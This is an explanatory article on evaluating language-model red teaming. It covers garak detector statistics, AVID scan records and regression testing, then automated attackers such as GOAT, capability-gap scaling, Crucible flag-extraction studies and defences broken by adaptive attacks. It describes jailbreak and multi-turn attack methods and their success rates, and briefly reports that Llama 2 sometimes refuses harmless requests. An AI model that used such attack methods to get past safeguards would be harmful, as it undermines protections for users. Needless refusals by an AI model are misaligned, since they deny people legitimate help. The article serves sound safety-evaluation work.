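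The less often a model fails, the larger the share of a detector's hits that are false alarms, so precision doesn't carry over from one scan to another as easily as this formula might suggest. Suppose testers measured the "good" detector's precision of 0.75 and recall of 0.6 on a labelled set of 100 failures and 100 acceptable replies. It flagged 60 of the failures and 20 of the acceptable replies, so f is 20%. In 1,000 replies from a model that fails 4% of the time, the same detector would flag 24 of the 40 failures and 192 of the 960 acceptable replies. Its precision would drop to 11%, and the measured failure rate would be 21.6%.

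Using a single pair of metrics also assumes that a detector's errors are the same for every target. This is doubtful for MitigationBypass, because its errors depend on how a model words its refusals. The garak team has said that a precise evaluation might need labelled replies from each target, and this applies to MitigationBypass more than to most detectors.

AVID's records don't include the garak release used for each scan. They have a version field, but records for Mistral Small from the same day show both 0.3.2 and 0.3.3, so the number more likely refers to AVID's own record format. The missing release matters for atkgen because garak has replaced the default toxicity classifier, and a tester needs to know which classifier produced a score before correcting it.

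### Z-scores, grades and aggregates

A pass rate of 39% on DanInTheWild sounds bad, but it may be normal for current models. garak therefore also compares each target with a group of reference models. If x is the target's pass rate for one probe and detector, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reference models' pass rates, the *Z-score* is

z = ( x − μ ) / σ

A positive Z-score means that the target passed more often than the average reference model. garak uses its own reference group, but the AVID scans can illustrate the arithmetic. On DanInTheWild, the five models have a mean pass rate of 33.3% and a standard deviation of 8.0 percentage points. Kimi and gpt-oss-20b get a Z-score of +0.7, even though they fail about 61% of the time. rnj-1 gets +0.5, LFM2 −0.3 and Mistral Small −1.6.

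On the slur probe, four models have a mean of 99.9% and a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. LFM2's single hit gives it a Z-score of −1.5, almost as bad as Mistral Small's −1.6 on DanInTheWild, which reflects 33 fewer passes than the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation turns a trivial difference into a large Z-score whenever the reference models score nearly the same. Software can prevent this by setting a minimum standard deviation. A minimum of 2 points would change LFM2's Z-score to −0.15.

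Z-scores can show that a model is unusually weak at something its competitors handle well, but not whether the competitors handle it well enough. They also depend on the reference group, so if garak's developers add newer and more resistant models to it, the Z-score of an unchanged target falls.

garak also turns scores into grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), which are easier to scan than several hundred percentages. AVID uses five coloured dots in a similar way. In the records above, scores of 99.6 and 100 have a blue dot, scores from 82.0 to 96.0 a green one, 50.0 to 64.1 yellow, 7.9 to 39.1 orange, and 3.1 or less red. LFM2's 7.9% on the DAN variations and Kimi's 39.1% on DanInTheWild therefore look alike at a glance.

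Grades also depend on sample size. One hit in 256 leaves the slur probe's dot blue, but one hit in 25 turns atkgen's dot green, so a model needs a perfect score to get the top mark on atkgen. A model with a true hit rate of 0.5% would miss that mark by chance in about one atkgen scan out of eight.

A reader who wants one number for the whole scan has to decide how much each probe counts. The three probes in the main table are enough to show the difficulty:

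| Target | Average of the three pass rates | All replies pooled |
|---|---|---|
| rnj-1-instruct | 79.0% | 70.0% |
| LFM2-24B-A2B | 75.5% | 66.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501 | 72.1% | 61.8% |

Pooling gives atkgen less than 5% of the weight because it has 25 replies and the others have 256 each. Averaging gives it a third, although its scores are the least certain. Adding more probes of a kind on which a model does well would raise both the pooled and the averaged score. garak's tier-based aggregate partly addresses these problems by sorting probes into tiers by how much a failure matters and giving the important ones more weight. This stops many minor probes from hiding a serious failure, but someone still has to decide what is serious, and the answer differs between a children's homework helper and a tool for security researchers. Any detector errors also affect the aggregate. If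 a tier contained both DanInTheWild and the slur probe, its score would mix the absence of a refusal phrase with the presence of a slur.

### Benchmark or regression test

The garak team argues against using results as a benchmark because configurations and settings differ. Configuration is less of a problem for the AVID scans than it would be for scans by unrelated users. The scans came from the same tool within four weeks, AVID lists Together AI, a company that runs open models for its customers, as the deployer of all five models, and the matching totals suggest similar configurations. But a failure in one setting may still be harmless in another, as the role-play results for LFM2 illustrate. DanInTheWild, as scored here, also seems not to meet the condition in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that complying with a prompt should amount to a failure.

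The same numbers also have a more modest use in *regression testing*. Software engineers run regression tests after every change to check that nothing that worked before has broken, and a developer can do the same with garak by scanning each new version of a model with the same settings. Most of the objections to benchmarks matter less here, because the developer compares the model only with its own past versions and already knows the setting in which it will run. A detector's constant bias also does less damage. If MitigationBypass wrongly fails a third of a model's replies in every scan, a sudden drop in the pass rate still means that something has changed. Majumdar has a related aim for AVID, whose software can import garak scans, and wants structured record-keeping to become part of development "rather than an afterthought".

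The samples in AVID's records would be too small to reliably detect some changes between model versions. A developer would need about 550 independent atkgen replies from each version, 22 times the default, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the toxicity rate from 4% to 8% at the usual 5% significance level. With 256 DanInTheWild replies per version, the developer could reliably detect only changes of about 12 percentage points or more, or somewhat smaller ones by comparing the results prompt by prompt.

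False alarms are the opposite problem. AVID lists 88 probes each for gpt-oss-20b and Kimi. A developer who compares two equally safe versions of a model on 88 probes will find, on average, about four differences that are significant at the 5% level. Rerunning those probes with new samples takes little extra testing and removes most of the false alarms.

A regression test also has to stay constant between model versions. The developer needs to record the garak release, the prompts, the detector, the system prompt and the number of replies, and to rescore old replies whenever a detector changes. This is simple with fixed lists of prompts but harder with atkgen, because its attacker responds to each version's replies. A developer can replay the attacks generated against the old version as a fixed list and also run atkgen afresh on the new version. The replay shows whether known failures have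 returned, and the new attacks may expose failures that the earlier conversations didn't reach.

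## Human testers and stronger automated attackers

The hit rates of 0% to 8% in the atkgen scans could mean that the targets are resistant or that the attacker, a version of GPT-2, is weak. Tests with stronger attacker models and with people show how much the result depends on the attacker.

### An attacker that plans

*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2025) describes the Generative Offensive Agent Tester (GOAT), an attacker developed at Meta that reasons about the conversation before it writes each message. The researchers gave a general-purpose language model a harmful goal and short descriptions of seven types of attack, and let it talk to the target.

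*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the attacker in more detail. Before each message, the attacker writes down what the target's last reply contained, how far the conversation has moved towards the goal, and which type of attack to use next. The target sees only the message that follows. The researchers didn't train the attacker for red teaming, but they chose a model that had learned to help with any request, because a model with ordinary safety training may refuse to attack.

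| | atkgen | GOAT |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker sees | The target's last reply | The whole conversation |
| Goal | Toxic text of any kind | One named harmful behaviour |
| Source of its methods | Training on old transcripts | Written descriptions of seven types of attack |
| Messages per conversation | Up to 5 | Up to 5 |
| Usual unit of the score | One reply | One goal, over ten conversations |

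GOAT can change its approach if a target refuses, or ask for the rest if the target partly complies. atkgen's attacker has neither the goal nor the memory to do this.

Pavlova and colleagues tested GOAT on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful behaviours. Within ten attempts, GOAT succeeded on 96% of them against Llama 3.1 8B, 91% against Llama 3.1 70B and 94% against GPT-4o. With only 100 behaviours, these rates are too close to rank the models.

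It is harder to tell how much the planning contributed. For the earlier version, the researchers compared GOAT with Crescendo, another automated multi-turn attacker, using the same underlying model for both. GOAT did better against every target, but both were limited to five messages, which favors GOAT because Crescendo escalates slowly and reaches its best results later. The researchers also found that GOAT depends heavily on the model behind it, since a weak one can lose track of the long instructions. A tester who runs GOAT with a small attacker model shouldn't expect these rates.

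### Ten attempts instead of one

If one attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because the attacker fails only if all k attempts fail. At p = 8%, ten attempts succeed about 57% of the time.

Each GOAT attempt is a whole conversation, and a goal counts as reached if a judge model marks any reply in any of ten conversations as unsafe. This gives the attacker up to 50 replies that could count as a hit. The four atkgen scans in AVID had a combined hit rate of 4% per reply. At that rate, 50 independent replies would include at least one hit 87% of the time. The difference in counting could therefore explain much of the apparent gap between atkgen's 4% and GOAT's 91% to 96%.

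This doesn't make atkgen nearly as strong as GOAT, which has to get the target to carry out a particular harmful request. Atkgen succeeds if the target makes any toxic remark.

The formula can also mislead when some goals are much easier than others. Here are three invented targets, each with an average success rate of 8% over 100 goals:

| How often one attempt succeeds | Average for one attempt | Success within ten attempts |
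|---|---|---|
| 8% of the time on every goal | 8% | 57% |
| 40% of the time on 20 goals, never on the other 80 | 8% | 20% |
| Always on 8 goals, never on the other 92 | 8% | 8% |

For the third target, the formula gives 57%, but the true figure is 8%. Extra attempts don't help there, because the attacker repeats its successes on the easy goals and its failures on the hard ones. The correct calculation applies the formula to each goal separately and averages the results. This average is never higher than the formula's result for the average success rate.

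If GOAT succeeds on 96% of goals within ten independent attempts, its average success rate for a single attempt must be between 28% and 96%, reaching 96% only if the same goals succeed every time. For Llama 3.1 70B, the range is 21% to 91%. The difference matters to a company that blocks a user after two or three suspicious conversations, so testers should also report the single-attempt rate, as the researchers did in the earlier version of the paper.

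It is reasonable to assume that attempts are independent for GOAT, which starts each conversation with no memory of previous ones, but not for people. A person who fails nine times has usually learned something, so the tenth attempt may be more likely to succeed than the first. In that case, the formula understates the chance that a persistent person eventually succeeds.

Repeated attempts also magnify the judge model's errors, as with toxicity probability, because a single false alarm in up to 50 replies counts as a successful attack.

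### The gap between attacker and target

Attacks should succeed more often when the attacker is stronger and less often when the target is stronger. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured both effects across more than 600 attacker-target pairs in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*.

The researchers used four automated attack methods, with 22 attacker models and 29 target models. They first fine-tuned the attackers so that none would refuse, since a refusal would have looked like a lack of skill. Each attacker then had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked. For each pair of attacker and target, the researchers kept the result of the best method.

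They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. For a given target, the important quantity was the gap between the two models' scores. The researchers calculated it on the *logit* scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%:

logit(s) = ln( s / (1 − s) )

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

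Their median curve for the attack success rate is then

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 · gap − 0.79

It gives these predictions:

| Attacker's exam score | Target's exam score | Predicted attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 71% |
| 60% | 60% | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | 8% |

The same attacker's success rate drops from 31% to 8% against a better target. The choice of judge mattered much less. In a smaller experiment, a more capable judge was better at picking the most promising prompt, but the chance that at least one of the 25 attempts worked hardly changed.

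Newer models tend to have both higher exam scores and more safety training, so the curve doesn't show whether capability or training makes them resistant. Four early Llama models suggest that training matters a great deal, because they resisted attacks far better than their exam scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues left Llama 2 and Llama 3 8B out of the median curve for this reason. They note that Llama 2 sometimes refuses harmless requests as well. Llama 2 7B was also the most resistant model in the early GOAT results, although GOAT still succeeded on 85% of goals against it.

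The small GPT-2 model in atkgen would probably score about 10% on MMLU-Pro, roughly what guessing would achieve. If a 2026 target scores 85%, the gap is about −3.9. If the curve applied to atkgen, it would predict an attack success rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000.

This figure is too precise to take seriously. The weakest attacker in the study was Llama 3.2 1B, a much newer and larger model than atkgen's GPT-2. For gaps below −3.5, the researchers report only that success rates didn't exceed 20%, so the actual rate could be well above 0.05%. All four methods also require the attacker to follow complicated instructions, which GPT-2 can't do. atkgen avoids this problem by using a specially trained attacker, but Panfilov and colleagues warn that such attackers may not fit the curve. They also counted compliance with harmful requests, not toxic remarks.

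A weak attacker should usually fail against a much more capable target, even if a better attacker would succeed. A clean atkgen scan of a 2026 model is therefore close to what a tester should expect, and it only slightly changes our estimate of the model's resistance. A toxic reply would be more informative, if a person confirms it, because it would show that even a weak attacker can succeed.

Panfilov and colleagues also use the curve to predict how often human attackers will succeed. They assign a human attacker an exam score of 89.8%. On the median curve, such an attacker would succeed 31% of the time against a target with the same score and 11% against one that scores 95%. They conclude that human red teaming will become less effective as models improve.

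The study used no human attackers, so its forecast depends on how well the four automated methods represent them. The researchers acknowledge that these methods don't cover everything a human tester might try, and that people use what they learn from one goal when pursuing the next. An exam score may also be a poor measure of human skill at attacking. Among the attacker models, success correlated most strongly with scores on the social science parts of the exam, which the researchers suggest may reflect psychological insight and persuasiveness. A person may be strong in both and still score poorly on other parts, such as chemistry.

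### People and programs on the same targets

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) directly compared human and automated attacks in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They work at Dreadnode, which runs Crucible, a website where users try to break into protected language models. Most users type their attacks into a chat window, but users can also write a program to send them. The study covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025.

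In most of the challenges, the user tries to extract a hidden text, called a flag, that the model has instructions to protect. Success is therefore easy to verify without a toxicity classifier or a list of refusal phrases. But the results may not carry over to slurs or abuse, since a model that reliably protects a flag can still produce offensive text.

The researchers counted each user's work on one challenge as one case. They compared the 347 cases in which the user automated at least some of the attempts with those in which the user worked only by hand.

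| | By hand | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 6,280 | 347 |
| Solved | 47.6% | 69.5% |
| Average attempts per case | 8.0 | 472.5 |
| Attempts for each solved case | about 17 | about 680 |

Mulla and colleagues describe the averages of 8.0 and 472.5 as attempts per session. That can't be right, because their 868 automated sessions would then contain more attempts than the whole dataset. If the figures are instead averages per case, the attempts they imply add up to almost exactly the reported total.

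Programs solved more challenges but used about 40 times as many attempts for each success (last row). If extra attempts carry no penalty, as on Crucible, the program has the advantage. If the target limits requests or blocks suspicious accounts, the person might do better.

Challenge difficulty doesn't seem to explain the gap in solve rates. Automated cases had the higher solve rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. Weighting each challenge's manual solve rate by its number of automated cases gives an overall manual rate of roughly 48%, almost unchanged.

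Differences between users are a more serious problem. People who write attack programs probably have more technical skill than the average visitor and are unlikely to give up after three tries. The way the researchers separated the groups made this worse. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and sessions with ten or fewer as manual, so someone who typed two messages and left counts as a manual failure. The study therefore partly compares persistent users with casual ones.

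The mixed approach didn't have the highest solve rate either. Users who only used automation solved 76.9% of their cases, while those who combined it with manual work solved 63.1%. Mulla and colleagues nevertheless recommend a combination, in which people think of a strategy and a program tries out the variations. This is sensible, but their solve rates don't show that it works better. The mixed rate may be lower because users combined the two approaches mainly on the challenges they found hardest.

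Manual solutions were faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones. The researchers point out that this is partly selection, because people don't write programs for challenges they can solve in two minutes. The time figures also conflict. The paper gives a median of 22 minutes for all successful users, longer than the median for either group, and it reports a manual solving time for a challenge that, according to its table, nobody solved by hand.

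The results also don't divide neatly by type of task. The researchers conclude that programs are better at systematic search and people at creative reasoning, but on one challenge they class as systematic search, people who succeeded were much faster than programs. Many of the differences between individual challenges also depend on very few automated cases. On a challenge called "turtle", automation had a success rate of 75%, compared with 8% for manual work, but only about four users had automated anything.

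*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), a newer paper that uses Dreadnode's software, makes a stronger claim about time. In its case study, a person described the objectives in ordinary language, and an AI agent chose, ran and scored the attacks. The agent completed 674 attacks with 7,727 trials in about three hours, which the paper presents as validation of its claim that such work used to take weeks. But the case study doesn't include a team that did the same work by hand, so it doesn't measure how much time the agent saved. It also doesn't show whether people would have needed anywhere near 7,727 trials to find the same problems.

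### Who writes the attacker's instructions

People influence an automated test even when they write none of the attacks. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 38 manual and 190 automated red-teaming efforts and found that the instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some defined harm in detail, while others left the definition to the attacker.

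The researchers then kept the attacker model, the attack method and the judge fixed and changed only the instructions. They took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human testers and rewrote each one for three kinds of harm and three levels of detail. The attacker produced 100 attacks from each of the 45 versions, and the researchers tried each attack on five targets, for 22,500 attempts.

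Very general and very specific descriptions of the harm led to more successful attacks than moderately specific ones. Short and long instructions did better than medium-length ones. Success rates were higher with examples and lower with explicit definitions of harm.

The results for length, examples and definitions are less certain than those for the level of detail, because the researchers varied only the level of detail systematically. The other properties largely came with the five original texts, and with so few texts it is hard to separate the effect of a definition from the effects of everything else in the same text. Changing the level of detail also changes the goal of the instruction as well as its wording, and one specific harm may be easier or harder to obtain than any harm in a broad category.

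Two companies could use the same attacker on the same target and get different success rates because they gave it different instructions. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions along with the results. This is simple for atkgen, whose attacker starts from an empty message. The record for a GOAT scan is longer, because it must include the goals, the descriptions of the seven attack types and the name of the attacker model.

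### What programs find and what people find

Programs are better at finding rare failures because they can make so many attempts. If one attempt in 100 exposes a failure, an average manual case on Crucible, with 8 attempts, would find it 8% of the time, while an average automated case, with 472 attempts, would find it 99% of the time.

Automated attackers also try wording that most people would not think of, such as the small talk in the 2022 DeepMind study. Panfilov and colleagues note that human testers often miss unnatural strings of text that search algorithms with access to a model's internals find. On Crucible, one automated run found its flag on attempt 614, with a prompt that contained a misspelt word. A person would probably have given up on that approach much earlier.

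Programs are also better suited to regression testing, because human testers may have lost interest in the old attacks or left the team.

People are still the main source of new kinds of attack. Panfilov and colleagues list several strategies that people discovered and that automated methods don't naturally find, even though the strategies work on many models. All seven of GOAT's attack types come from human red teaming or published research, while the automated attacker chooses among them and combines them. Pavlova and colleagues want automation to cover known risks so that human testers can look for new ones.

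A person can also notice a failure that nobody told them to look for. GOAT's judge checks the target's replies against a given goal. If the target reveals a customer's phone number while refusing to write malware, the judge may well record a pass, but a human tester would probably stop and investigate.

But human testers can be as repetitive as a badly trained attacker model. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) that testers with limited time returned to the same area of risk because harmful output was easy to get there. A deadline, like a reward for each successful attack, encourages repeating what works, and areas that take more effort may go untested.

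The most demanding tests use both human and automated attackers and adapt the attacks to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

### Red teaming as reassurance

Companies and governments often cite red teaming as evidence that an AI system is safe. In 2024, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues investigated whether this is justified by examining six public exercises, including the DeepMind study and Anthropic's work with crowdworkers, and surveying 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it or what a report should contain, and concluded that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

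All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. The researchers worry that red teaming could become "an approval-stamping process", in which a company announces that it has tested a model without revealing what it found or fixed. They also say that an internal team may hesitate to recommend blocking its own company's product, while an external team usually lacks the power to block it.

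All six models were released to the public, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers found their cases by searching public reports and news stories, and a company that abandons a model after testing has little reason to publish a report about it. Releasing a model after red teaming can also be reasonable if the developer has fixed the problems, though in several cases there was too little public information to tell whether it had.

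In every case Feffer and colleagues studied, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and they don't recommend giving it up. They object to treating one exercise as proof of safety, since it covers a limited set of failures and depends on the testers' skills and time. Crowdworkers in their sample spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two companies described expert testing that lasted six or seven months.

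They want reports to state at least what resources the exercise used, whether it met goals set in advance, what the developer changed as a result and what other tests the model went through. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a claim that a model resisted 96% of attacks is based on 25 replies to a GPT-2 attacker or on half a year of work by specialists.
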